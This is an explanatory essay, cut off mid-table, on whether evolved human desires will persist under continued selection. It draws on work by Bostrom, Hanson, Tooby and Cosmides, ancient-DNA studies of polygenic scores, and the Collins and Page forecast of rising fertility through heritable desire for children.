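# Will evolved human desires last? Selection, human nature and the long-run future of what people value

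## What it would mean for evolved desires to be lost

An evolved desire is a motivation that people have because having it helped their ancestors leave descendants. The usual examples are hunger, lust, the wish for company, the wish for admiration and the pleasure of play. Most research on these desires concerns their origins. A smaller literature is about whether people, or whatever comes after people, will still have them after many more generations of genetic, cultural and technological change, and whether it would matter if they did not.

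Two early discussions of whether our descendants will want what we want are *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a short post by the economist Robin Hanson to an online discussion list, and *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a longer essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* lists the essay as a working paper from 2001.

### What a desire is for and what a person wants

Most people want sex and like sweet food, but hardly anyone wants as many descendants as possible. On the standard evolutionary account, people have these desires because ancestors who had them left more descendants than neighbours who didn't. So the function of a desire (the past effect that explains why it spread) can be quite different from its object (what the person wants, such as a slice of cake).

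In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons argued that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past. He was responding to colleagues who were counting the children of people with different habits. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anyone reproduce today. Following Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, he also denied that a brain could run on a general drive to maximise offspring. Such a drive would be like a chess program whose only rule is "win", which doesn't pick out any move. A working program needs particular things to look for, just as an animal needs particular appetites and fears.

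The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides's label for organisms, "adaptation-executers". The wiki gives the example of people whose diet has too many calories and too few micronutrients. They don't start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, as they would if taste buds tracked fitness.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the mechanism with the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector". When an animal tastes a bitter berry and spits it out, the taste weeds out a bad response early and with little harm, where poisoning would otherwise have done so later. A vicarious selector works only while the cue and the danger or benefit occur together, and in a new environment they may not. Symons gives the case of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest who had only recently been introduced to tobacco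 and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work two hours for a twelve-hour supply, and walk back the same day. Heavy smokers passed up food and goods to do this, even though material wealth is associated with success in obtaining wives among Efe men. Symons does not find this puzzling, because nothing in evolutionary theory implies that smoking should be adaptive.

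### Fitness, selection and heritability

Fitness is the expected success of a trait or its bearers in leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. Symons, citing the biologist Alan Grafen, treats it as the average result of a design, not the number of children one individual has. A man killed by lightning at twenty may therefore have had the same fitness as his identical twin, who goes on to have six children. Fitness also depends on the environment, so a sweet tooth that helped a hungry forager may not help an office worker.

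Selection is a change in how common traits are, caused by some variants leaving more copies than others. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* lists three conditions for selection to produce evolution: individuals must vary in the trait, the variation must affect survival or reproduction, and the variation must be heritable. Without heritability, selection can change the make-up of one generation without affecting the next.

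Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* distinguishes a broad sense, which counts every kind of genetic variation, from a narrow sense, written h², which counts only the additive kind, where each gene variant contributes its own amount to the trait. Forecasts of evolution use the narrow sense. Researchers often estimate it from twins. If the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.8.

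Heritability concerns differences between people, not how genes build a desire in any one person. Symons points out that consistent selection for a trait tends to use up the genetic variation in it, which usually drives heritability towards zero. A desire that every human being shares could therefore depend on genes as much as the heart does and still have a heritability near zero. Low heritability is not evidence that culture produced a desire, but it does mean that selection has little genetic variation to act on until mutation supplies more. For most evolved desires, the variation that matters to selection is probably in strength. Nearly everybody wants company, for example, but some people want it far more than others.

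### How fast selection could move a desire

Geneticists have a simple formula for the speed of such change, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among those who become parents minus its average in their whole generation. R, the response, is the change in the average from that generation to the next. Parents differ from the average partly because of genes, which their children can inherit, and partly because of upbringing and luck, which the formula assumes they do not pass on. So on average, the children keep only the fraction h² of their parents' distance from the mean.

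For example, in 1897 plant breeders in Illinois had a population of maize whose kernels averaged 4.78% oil. They bred from 24 plants that averaged 5.2%, and the offspring averaged 5.1%. So S was 0.42, R was 0.32, and the heritability was about 0.76. According to LibreTexts, the breeders and their successors kept selecting for oil, and by 2004 the line had reached 22.1%.

If the strength of a desire has a heritability of 0.3, and parents, each counted once per child, average 0.2 standard deviations above the population mean, then the average strength of the desire rises by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 standard deviations, per generation. If both figures held steady, it would rise by one standard deviation in about 17 generations, or four to five centuries at 25 to 30 years per generation. The average person would then feel the desire as strongly as someone at about the 84th percentile does today. A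 desire would weaken in the same way if people who felt it strongly had fewer children than others.

The weakest part of the 17-generation figure is its assumption that the response to selection stays steady. Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls the response to a single generation of selection reasonably predictable and the response over many generations much less so, because selection changes gene frequencies and therefore heritability. The selection differential also varies. Over several decades on one Galápagos island, the biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant saw selection on a ground finch reverse direction a number of times. Seventeen generations ago was roughly the sixteenth century, and it is hard to think of a pressure on human reproduction that has stayed constant since then. The figure is best read as a rate of change rather than a prediction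 of where desires will end up.

But weak selection can produce large changes over time. Red deer isolated on Jersey shrank from an estimated 200 kg to 36 kg within 6,000 years. A LibreTexts exercise on this case assumes five-year generations and a heritability of 0.5. On those assumptions, the deer lost about 0.14 kg per generation. For that to happen, the deer that bred needed to be only about 0.27 kg lighter than average, too small a difference for anyone watching the herd to notice.

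Culture, as well as genes, can change what people desire. Cultural evolution is change in learned beliefs, norms and practices through copying, invention and the differing success of those who hold them. It can happen within a generation, since a person can pick up a new ambition from a friend in an afternoon. The breeder's equation does not describe this process. Bostrom has remarked elsewhere that social and technological development, rather than biological evolution, is now the main source of change in the human condition.

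### Evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom observes that if people wanted to maximise their offspring, men would donate as much sperm as they could to sperm banks and women would become egg donors, but few do. Sperm banks turn most applicants away, which slightly weakens the example, but the point still holds because most men never think of applying. Couples in rich countries also often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep any extra children alive.

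Bostrom calls this condition evolutionary disequilibrium, a state in which evolved motives no longer maximise fitness because the environment has changed faster than they have. The obvious change is contraception, which lets people act on a desire for sex without having children.

Symons objects to describing modern behaviour as "off track", because human beings never had a drive to maximise fitness that they could stray from. His objection is a reason not to read "disequilibrium" as meaning that something has gone wrong with people. The term does imply that selection could change their desires. Bostrom suggests that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would probably evolve preferences that lead to more offspring in present conditions, perhaps a direct desire for reproductive success or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Culture might produce a similar change sooner,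 if ideas favouring large families became dominant. Fertility data are needed to estimate how strong this selection is, and society will not in fact stay as it is.

### Five ways to lose a desire

"Losing" a desire can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

In the plainest sense, an evolved desire is lost when nobody has the capacity to feel it any more. The desire could weaken slowly until it disappears, or everyone who has it could die without successors. The breeder's equation describes how the average strength of a desire changes, and that average can fall a long way before the capacity is gone.

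A desire can also survive intact while those who have it become a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom distinguishes this from extinction as one of two senses in which one type can outcompete another. If a community of one million people keeps its numbers and way of life while the nine million others around it grow by 1% a year, its share of the total falls from a tenth to less than a thousandth after 500 years, though its members would notice no loss from the inside. Hanson's later post *On Evolved Values* argues that if people are content to live by present values and leave reproduction to others, tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

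Sometimes people keep a desire and never act on it. Bostrom mentions in passing that some beings under severe competition might survive only by keeping their inclinations "perpetually suppressed". To an outside observer this could look like a lost desire, but the behaviour can come back if the pressure lifts. The behaviour may not stay recoverable forever. A desire that never affects what people do cannot affect how many children they have, so selection would no longer maintain it.

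The object of a desire can also change while the psychological mechanism behind it stays the same. Symons once proposed, as a rough and preliminary hypothesis, that people form their standard of facial attractiveness by unconsciously averaging the faces they see. If he is right, someone who grows up in a modern city, seeing a far wider range of faces than any ancestor did, will find different people attractive from someone who grows up in a village, even with no genetic difference between them. Whether a desire has been lost depends on how it is described. People still want an attractive partner, but they may no longer want one with the particular look their ancestors preferred.

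Finally, people might edit a desire out on purpose, in themselves or in their children. Bostrom lists genetic selection, gene therapy and cognitive enhancement drugs among the emerging means of modifying human nature directly. HedWeb's *Reproductive Revolution* predicts that parents will increasingly choose their children's genes for their likely psychological effects, and that this "unnatural" selection will replace natural selection. "Replace" is too strong, because deliberate choice would add a new source of variation and selection would go on acting on the results. *The future of values* points out that even if all parents could give their children exactly their own values, some parents would have more children than others, and humanity's values would still drift.

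### Whether it will happen and whether it would be bad

Whether human desires will change is a factual question for genetics, demography and history, but much thinking about the future skips it. Bostrom (1998), in *What Is Transhumanism?*, complained that futurology and nearly all political thought assume that the human condition is basically constant and that only wealth, tools and culture can change.

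Counting births can't settle whether the change would be bad, because that is a question about values. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its "victory" would not be a good thing. It is also a mistake to infer that a prospect is unlikely because it would be awful. Predicting whether human desires will last therefore doesn't commit a person to being glad or sorry about the outcome.

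Whether losing evolved desires would be bad can also depend on the kind of loss. Bostrom counts even the shrinking share as a disaster, because others would use up resources that could have supported a larger number of worthwhile lives. Someone who cares only that such lives continue somewhere could accept all of Bostrom's factual premises and would still be much less troubled by it.

The phrase "transient phase" tends to blur the two questions. Bostrom uses it factually, to say that the conditions that once favoured consciousness and enjoyable activities may turn out to be a transient phase in the history of intelligent life. He plainly thinks that losing them would be terrible. Other writers describe humanity as a phase in order to recommend moving on from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical article in The New Atlantis, calls these writers "extinctionists" and reports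 their claim that the end of biological humanity is "not only possible but necessary". "Necessary" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that the end of humanity is inevitable or that it should not be prevented.

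## How stable human nature has been so far

In theory, steady selection could shift the strength of a desire by a standard deviation in four or five centuries. To find out whether anything like this has happened, people usually ask whether human nature is the same now as it was in the Stone Age. Some philosophers of biology think this question is confused, because they don't believe that human nature exists.

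### What "human nature" could mean

The philosopher of biology David Hull made the best-known case against human nature in a 1986 article. He rejected the idea of a human essence, a set of properties that every human being has and nothing else has. Biologists define species by descent instead, so a dog born without a tail or a sense of smell is still a dog. Individuals also vary, so it is hard to find any property that all humans have and no other animal does. Hull allowed that a species might now and then have such a property, but called these cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare".

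A defender of essences might fall back on a statistical definition, and count a creature as human if it has enough of the traits on some list. Hull replied that taxonomists had already tried to define species by clusters of traits and found that they could divide the same organisms in indefinitely many ways.

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepts that Hull refuted essences and defends a more modest idea of human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. A description of it would resemble an entry in a field guide to birds. It would include walking on two legs, fear at an unexpected noise and the care of children by both parents. Other animals can have these traits too, and a person who no longer feels fear after a brain injury is no less human.

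One objection is that this notion doesn't deserve the name "human nature", since it neither defines humans nor sets a standard for what a normal human is like. Machery answers that it is still informative, because calling bias against outsiders part of human nature means denying that upbringing alone explains it. A harder objection is that evolution contributes to everything people have in common, even the belief that water is wet, which nobody could form without a sense of touch. Machery replies that only some common traits have an evolutionary history, in the sense of being modifications of older traits. Human shame is probably a modified version of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and great apes, whereas the belief that water is wet is not a modification of an older trait.

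Machery's definition is useful because it makes "human nature is stable" a claim that evidence could refute, and Machery says that human nature might change. But the definition measures change only coarsely, because it depends only on whether most people have a trait. If everyone's desire for company fell by half, human nature in this sense would be unchanged. Machery also leaves out traits that differ between the sexes, so that the notion covers what people have in common. That would exclude any part of sexual desire that men and women don't share, which seems a lot to leave out when the question is whether desires will last. Hull's word "temporary" also still applies, because nothing about being human guarantees that a person's descendants will keep any particular desire.

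### Why complex desires should be nearly universal

Most evolved desires are probably complicated machinery. To want a mate, a person has to recognise possible mates, compare them, and turn the result into attention, effort and sometimes jealousy. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that machinery like this must be nearly the same in everyone.

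Their argument starts from sexual reproduction. A child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together. Suppose, for illustration, that a psychological mechanism depends on particular versions of 20 genes, and that a person has a 50% chance of having each one, independently of the rest. Only about one person in a million would have the full set. If the chance were 90% for each gene, 12% of people would have the set, and at 99% the figure would be 82%. So a mechanism that depends on many genes can work reliably in every generation only if nearly everyone has nearly all of the required versions.

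Tooby and Cosmides compare an organism to a car engine, which still runs if a part works slightly better or worse than usual but stops if someone swaps in a part of a radically different design. They therefore expect heritable differences between people to be mostly differences of degree. In their example, everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression, but genes affect how much provocation sets it off, so some people have a "shorter fuse" than others.

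This leaves open why people vary so much genetically. Tooby and Cosmides attribute the variation to parasites. A germ that has adapted to one person's proteins has to adapt again to infect a neighbour whose proteins are different, so rare variants protect the people who carry them. They compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, one built of wood, one of brick and one of stone. A family could live equally well in any of them, but termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two. On this view, much of the heritable variation in personality is a side effect of the variation in proteins.

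The argument serves its purpose well and allows few exceptions. One is a single genetic switch between two designs, such as male and female bodies, when everyone carries the genes for both. But the argument is about how much people differ at one time, so it doesn't follow that the common design will last. Selection can still change how easily a desire is triggered. If it kept weakening a desire, that desire could become too faint to affect anyone's behaviour while all of its machinery was still in place.

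A complex mechanism has many interdependent parts and is easy to break, so it keeps working only while selection removes the mutations that damage it. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, have repeatedly lost their eyes, which are complex adaptations. So although Tooby and Cosmides's reasoning makes it very unlikely that people will evolve a complex new desire within a few thousand years, it gives much less assurance that they will keep an old one that no longer affects reproduction.

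### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Geneticists can now look directly for past changes of degree by comparing the DNA of people who lived at different times. Much of this work uses polygenic scores. To build one, researchers survey the DNA of very many people and record, for each of many genetic variants, whether its carriers have slightly more or less of some trait. A person's score is the sum of the small effects of the variants they carry.

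The largest study so far is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty in such work is migration. If farmers move into a region and bring a variant with them, the variant becomes more common there without any selection. To account for this, Akbari and colleagues measured how closely each person was related to every other person. They then tested whether the date at which people lived helped to predict how common a variant was, beyond what relatedness already predicted.

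The researchers found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%, compared with 21 in the best previous study. The favoured variant at a typical place had an advantage of a little under 1% per generation. Many of the variants affect immunity and blood. The researchers could not detect any excess of selection among variants known to affect psychiatric and behavioural traits.

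The polygenic scores complicate this apparent evidence that the mind has been stable. Over ten thousand years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for bipolar disorder by 0.63. Scores rose by 0.74 for performance on intelligence tests, 0.63 for years of schooling and 1.12 for household income. The score for light skin, among the strongest signals in the study, rose by 1.80. Akbari and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by the number of variants involved. Selection on immunity acted strongly on a few variants at a time, whereas selection on brain traits was spread over so many that hardly any single one stands out. They had to remove 825 places in the genome before the schizophrenia signal disappeared. This pattern of many slight adjustments, with no sign of a new design, is roughly what one would expect from Tooby and Cosmides's argument.

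The method assumes that selection on each variant pushed in the same direction at all times and places, which is often false. One variant, which greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose from almost nothing to about 9% of the population between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. The signals for schooling, income and test scores also come mostly from before 2,000 years ago, and fade towards zero after that. All directional selection together accounts for only about 2% of the changes in variant frequency, and migration, chance and fluctuating selection account for the rest.

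Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas, and found 31 clear signals of selection, compared with 479 in West Eurasia. The difference probably has more to do with sample size and method than with geography, but it means that nobody can yet say whether the shifts in scores for behaviour also happened outside West Eurasia.

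### Selection in living populations

Researchers studying living people can measure whether those who differ in some trait or score also differ in how many children they have, and work out how the next generation's average should change.

Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2010), in *Natural selection in a contemporary human population*, studied women in the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed the health of families in a Massachusetts town since 1948. The sample was small by later standards, at a little over 2,000 women (NESCent, *Are humans still evolving?*). The researchers measured how strongly selection was acting on several medical traits and estimated how those traits vary together genetically. From this they predicted that by 2409 the town's women would be 2 cm shorter and 1 kg heavier than they would have been without selection. The forecast assumes that the same selection pressures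 last for 400 years. Ewbank, the demographer who did the statistics, told Time that a new school-lunch programme could cancel the whole effect.

An Icelandic study was much larger, and the researchers could check its forecast against what had already happened. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) used a national genealogy to count the children of 109,120 people and calculated each person's polygenic score for schooling. Women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation increase in the score, and men had 0.054 fewer. Most of the difference came from very early births. When the researchers excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the correlation between a woman's score and her number of children disappeared.

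From these figures, Kong and colleagues calculated that the average score should be falling by 0.0104 standard deviations per decade. When they compared people born in different years, the fall looked almost twice as fast, partly because people with high scores tend to live longer, so those who survived to give a blood sample in old age had unusually high scores. Among people born from 1940 onwards, where death distorts the comparison much less, the fall was 0.0122 per decade, close to the prediction. They settled on 0.010 as a reasonable and probably cautious figure.

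Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, looked at 33 scores in 409,629 British people. Several scores rose or fell steadily across 30 years of births, by about 5% of a standard deviation in total. Some of this could be due to emigration or to the kind of person who volunteers for a medical database. Volunteer bias is a problem in this research. When they reweighted their sample to resemble the population it came from, the estimated effects of selection grew by an average of 48%.

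They also found that selection was several times stronger among people with low incomes than among people with high incomes. Scores linked to larger families among women who became mothers young tended to be linked to smaller families among women who started late. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern with an economic model. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also means losing more earnings when taking time off work to look after them. In the model, the lost earnings have the larger effect for people on low wages, and the two effects roughly cancel out for people on high wages. If that is right, the labour market produces much of the selection, and a change in wages or childcare could weaken or reverse it.

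Evidence from other countries also suggests that the pressure depends on circumstances. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection for having a first child early was about twice as strong among women with only primary education as among graduates. The fastest recorded response to selection may be in a historical Canadian population with very high fertility. According to the review *The Biodemography of Fertility*, women's average age at first birth there fell by about three years over 140 years, and the researchers attributed the fall to selection.

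### How long a shift of one standard deviation would take

These studies report their results in different units, so the table converts each rate into the number of years it would take, if constant, to move the average by one standard deviation.

| Source | What moved | Measured rate | Years for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbari and colleagues | Score for light skin | +1.80 per 10,000 years | 5,600 |
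| Akbari and colleagues | Score for household income | +1.12 per 10,000 years | 8,900 |
| Akbari and colleagues | Score for schizophrenia | −0.74 per 10,000 years | 13,500 |
| Akbari and colleagues | Score for schooling | +0.63 per 10,000 years | 16,000 |
| Byars and colleagues | Women's height | −2 cm in 400 years | 1,200 to 1,400 |
| Kong and colleagues | Score for schooling | −0.010 per decade | 1,000 |
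| Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui | Scores with clear trends | about 0.05 in 30 years | 600 |

(The row for height assumes that women's heights have a standard deviation of six or seven centimetres.)

Every row except height is about a score, and a score can move much further than the trait it is meant to predict. The Icelandic score accounts for only 3.74% of the variation in schooling. Moving it by one standard deviation would change expected schooling by about a fifth of a standard deviation, so at the measured rate schooling would take around 5,000 years to change by one standard deviation. But the score misses most of the genes involved. If the missing genes behave like the ones in the score, and genes account for 30% of the variation in schooling, Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic component is falling by 0.028 of its own standard deviations per decade. If that extrapolation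 is right, the same change in schooling would take about 650 years.

The table shows a large gap between the ancient rates and the modern ones. At the Icelandic rate, the schooling score would fall by ten standard deviations in ten thousand years, whereas in West Eurasia it rose by about 0.6 standard deviations over the last ten thousand. The comparison is rough because the two studies built their scores from different surveys, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large or change its direction. The obvious explanation is that a population can move quickly in one direction for a few generations, but many of those movements cancel out over hundreds of generations. Kong and colleagues suggest that selection on schooling may be partly cyclical, since at some stage of human evolution it must have favoured the variants that it is now removing.

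Changes in the environment can also outweigh the genetic trend. If the Icelandic extrapolation is right, genetic change is lowering IQ by about 0.3 points per decade. Between 1932 and 1978, measured IQ rose ten times as fast, by about 3 points per decade, according to a meta-analysis that Kong and colleagues cite.

### Why a score for schooling is not a score for a desire

None of these studies measured a desire. No ancient-DNA series tracks the love of children or the wish for admiration, and the nearest available score is not an adequate substitute.

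There were no schools for most of the period that Akbari and colleagues studied, so selection was not favouring a taste for education. They tried to find out what it was favouring by separating the part of the schooling score that reflects cognitive ability from the part that doesn't, but both parts showed about the same signal. They also found that the variants behind higher schooling scores overlap heavily with the variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. So selection might have been acting on metabolism, and the schooling score might have changed as a side effect.

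The study found strong selection in West Eurasia for a version of the gene ADH1B that lowers the risk of alcoholism. ADH1B codes for an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, so the variant changes how the body processes a drink. People who carry it may be no less fond of company, relief or intoxication, so the variant's link to a lower risk of alcoholism doesn't show that the people of West Eurasia were losing their desire for drink.

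There is slightly better evidence that the Icelandic score reflects motivation. Among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so the score must reflect something besides time spent in education. Kong and colleagues hypothesize that it partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and delay gratification. Even if they are right, a change in patience would not show which desires people had, because patience affects how people pursue nearly all their desires.

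Parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in, so researchers using survey data can mistake an effect of the parents' behaviour for a direct effect of the child's own genetic variants. They can separate the two by comparing relatives, but those studies have much smaller samples.

Another source of error is population structure, the tendency of people with different ancestries to live in different places and circumstances. Suppose that northerners in a country eat better and grow taller, and that a variant with no effect on height is more common in the north. A survey of the whole country will wrongly link that variant to tallness. A score built from thousands of such small errors will be high wherever people have northern ancestry. If northerners later move south, the average score there will rise, and it will look as though selection had favoured tall people.

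This is a serious problem in practice. When Akbari and colleagues tested for a trend in the height score without correcting for structure, they got a result with odds against chance of more than 10^158 to one. After they made the correction, there was no significant trend. Of the 38 individual signals from five earlier searches, 20 also failed to hold up in their data, in most cases apparently because of structure.

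The results for schooling have held up better. Akbari and colleagues repeated the test with effects measured in East Asians, whose population structure is unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and found the same trend. They found it again with effects measured within families, but only weakly, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.03. It is therefore reasonable to believe that selection changed something connected with these variants, though we don't know how, or whether, this affected people's inner experience.

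### The same motives in different societies

The main evidence that desires have been stable long predates genetics. It comes from travellers, traders and anthropologists, who have found that they can nearly always understand what people in other societies want, though the details vary enormously. Foragers, farmers and city dwellers alike share meals, gossip, fall in love, get jealous, dote on their children and care what others think of them.

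Present-day foragers are as many generations removed from the Stone Age as everyone else, so they are not living ancestors. Comparing them with other people is still informative because some populations have been apart for so long. People reached Australia roughly 50,000 years ago, and their descendants had very little contact with Europe until the last few centuries. If Aboriginal Australians and Europeans both want company and respect, the simplest explanation is that their common ancestors did too, and that neither line has lost those desires since.

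Written records cover a shorter period. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, parts of which are about 4,000 years old, a king grieves for a friend, dreads his own death and hopes for lasting fame. This is weaker evidence of stable desires than it seems, because scribes tended to copy stories that still moved them, so stories about motives people no longer felt might not have survived.

Genetic comparisons between populations support the same conclusion. Tooby and Cosmides report that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within any one group, and only about 7% between the large groups called races. Groups differ in the proportions of the variants they share, and one group hardly ever has a gene that another lacks. This makes it unlikely that any population has a desire that others don't, though the strength of desires could still differ. Differing proportions can go with large differences in a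 trait, as they do in skin colour.

How uniform people seem also depends on whether one compares their psychology or their behaviour. *The Adapted Mind*, a collection that Tooby and Cosmides edited with the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, starts from the premise that human nature is universal in its psychological mechanisms but not in cultural behaviour. This is sensible, because the same mechanism can produce different behaviour in different conditions. But it also makes the claim too easy to defend, since one can explain away any difference in behaviour as the same mechanism responding to different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides propose a stricter test of whether people's responses vary with their circumstances in the particular way that a well-designed mechanism would produce.

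Good data for such tests are scarce. Ryan and Jethá (2005), in *Universal human traits*, complain that evolutionary psychologists habitually study undergraduates and that claims of universality often lack relevant data from foraging societies. This complaint weakens detailed claims, such as those about exactly which features people prefer in a partner, much more than it weakens the claim that people everywhere want partners, food and friends, which can be supported without questionnaires.

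Cross-cultural evidence would also miss the kind of change that geneticists have been finding. If the average strength of some desire had risen by half a standard deviation since farming began, anthropologists could not tell, because many people differ from their neighbours by more than that. So we can recognise the motives in *Gilgamesh* and still accept that selection has been active for the last ten thousand years.

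### Over what timescale "stable" is a fair description

The list of human desires can fairly be called stable over the last ten thousand years, and probably over the last fifty thousand. Tooby and Cosmides's argument suggests that a complex new desire could hardly have appeared in that time, and the similarity between long-separated populations suggests that no widespread desire disappeared. But the list has plainly changed over several million years. If Machery is right, for example, shame took its present form after the human line split from those of the other apes.

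Nobody has measured the average strength of any desire over a period long enough to matter. If desires have changed about as fast as the ancient scores for behaviour did, which is only a guess, five hundred years would shift them by about 0.04 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. Ten thousand years would shift them by about 0.7, so the average person today would feel a desire as strongly as someone at about the 76th percentile did when farming was new. That would be a real change, but modern people would still be well within the ancient range.

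This record is a poor guide to the effects of constant pressure. Akbari and colleagues note that if selection had been this widespread and steady for tens of thousands of years, there would now be many variants that everyone in one part of the world carries and no one in another does. Earlier studies have found only a handful. The most likely explanation is that selection kept changing direction, although they also suggest that it may have intensified as ways of life began to change more quickly. Selection is sometimes steady, though, and up to a third of the variants in their study look as if it has favoured them ever since they arose. Reliable contraception could become another steady pressure if it lasts, because it makes the number of children people have depend much more on how many they want.

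## The desire for children as a test case

Selection should act more directly on the desire for children than on any other desire. Where people can choose how many children to have, wanting them strongly affects how many descendants they leave, while a taste for music does so only indirectly, if at all. Governments also count births, so forecasts about this desire can be checked against those counts.

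### How contraception separated sex from children

For most of human history, people did not need to want children to have them. A couple who wanted sex and stayed together usually became parents, and usually loved the baby once it arrived. Abstinence, withdrawal and infanticide gave people some control, but family size depended heavily on when a woman married, how fertile the couple were and how many of their children survived. Someone who longed for a big family could easily end up with the same number of children as someone who wanted none.

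Reliable contraception changed this. In *Fertility is going to go up* (2013), the economist Jason Collins lists some differences between people that, because of the pill, affect how many children they have. People vary in how much they want children, whether they are willing to take the pill, how carefully they follow the instructions, and how their bodies respond to it.

The heritability of fertility can rise without any change in people's genes. Suppose that some genetic variants make people keener to have children. These variants explain none of the variation in family size while that keenness has no effect on it, but they explain some once people can act on their wishes. Selection could not have removed the variants earlier, because they made no difference to reproduction.

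*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) reviews evidence that fertility became more heritable as birth rates fell. Among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before the decline began and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. It was still substantial among twins born between 1953 and 1964. Most estimates for modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4. An American study found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for the number of children people wanted, thought ideal or expected to have. These figures are about the closest available to a measured heritability for an evolved desire.

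Twin studies will overestimate the genetic contribution if identical twins copy each other's decisions about children more than fraternal twins do. Methods that compare unrelated people avoid this problem and also find a genetic contribution. But the Danish figures changed a great deal within a few decades, and Collins and Page note that different genes may be responsible in different countries. If the relevant genes also change from one generation to the next, selection may repeatedly start over on new ones.

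In modern conditions, selection seems to favour having more children, even though parents with few children can invest more in each of them. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, found that having a small family improves descendants' social position but reduces their number. Collins and Page cite a study in which the genetic influences on people's number of children and number of grandchildren were identical.

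### A forecast of rising fertility

United Nations forecasters assume that once a country has moved from large families to small ones, its fertility will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection equals heritability times the selection differential.

To find the selection differential, they compared the average number of children per woman with the average family size among the children. Suppose that five women have one child each and five have three. The women have two children on average. But 15 of the 20 children come from three-child families, so the average family size among the children is 2.5. The gap arises because larger families contribute more children, and it always equals the variance of family size divided by the mean.

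Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a steady average rate. Its variance equals its mean. If f is the mean number of children per woman, then:

average family size per child = f + f/f = f + 1

The average child therefore comes from a family one larger than the mean, whatever the mean is. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is:

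R = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 children per generation

Collins and Page divided each generation into six steps of five years, so selection adds 0.05 children per woman at each step. Europe's fertility was about 1.6 in 2010–15. Seventeen steps add 0.85, so fertility should be about 2.45 in 2095–2100. Their full simulation gives 2.46, compared with 1.83 in the base model, which uses the UN's method.

Collins and Page project 2.21 children per woman worldwide in 2095–2100, compared with 1.82 in the base model. They project a world population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, with less than a 5% chance that it will stabilise this century. The two forecasts hardly differ for Africa, because most African countries had not yet reached the stage at which Collins and Page apply their equation.

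Much of the result in the European calculation comes from assuming that selection adds 0.3 children every generation indefinitely. The model has no separate number for how many children people want. The Poisson distribution is also an awkward choice. If everyone had the same expected family size and differed only by luck, family sizes would follow a Poisson distribution, but their heritability would be zero. The distribution is better treated as a rough guess at how much family sizes vary. If most people had close to two children, so that the variance was only half the mean, selection would add 0.15 children per generation instead of 0.3.

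Collins and Page say that new environmental shocks or lifestyles could delay the rise in fertility, such as virtual reality attractive enough to change how people interact. But they suspect that many of the big shocks are over in rich countries, since people there already control their fertility, few children die, and women's employment is close to men's. To keep fertility low, a new influence would have to differ from those that the growing part of the population has already withstood.

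### Why large families may not be enough

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) argue in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a population can shrink even if some members have large families and their children tend to do the same. Their model includes only women and divides them into high-fertility and low-fertility types.

In their example, a high-fertility woman has 1.2 daughters on average, and each daughter has an 80% chance of becoming a high-fertility adult. A low-fertility woman has 0.33 daughters, each with a 75% chance of becoming a low-fertility adult. The rest switch type. Multiplying the number of daughters by these chances gives a matrix of four numbers:

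| Daughters who become | Per high-fertility mother | Per low-fertility mother |
|---|---|---|
| High-fertility adults | 0.80 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.0825 |
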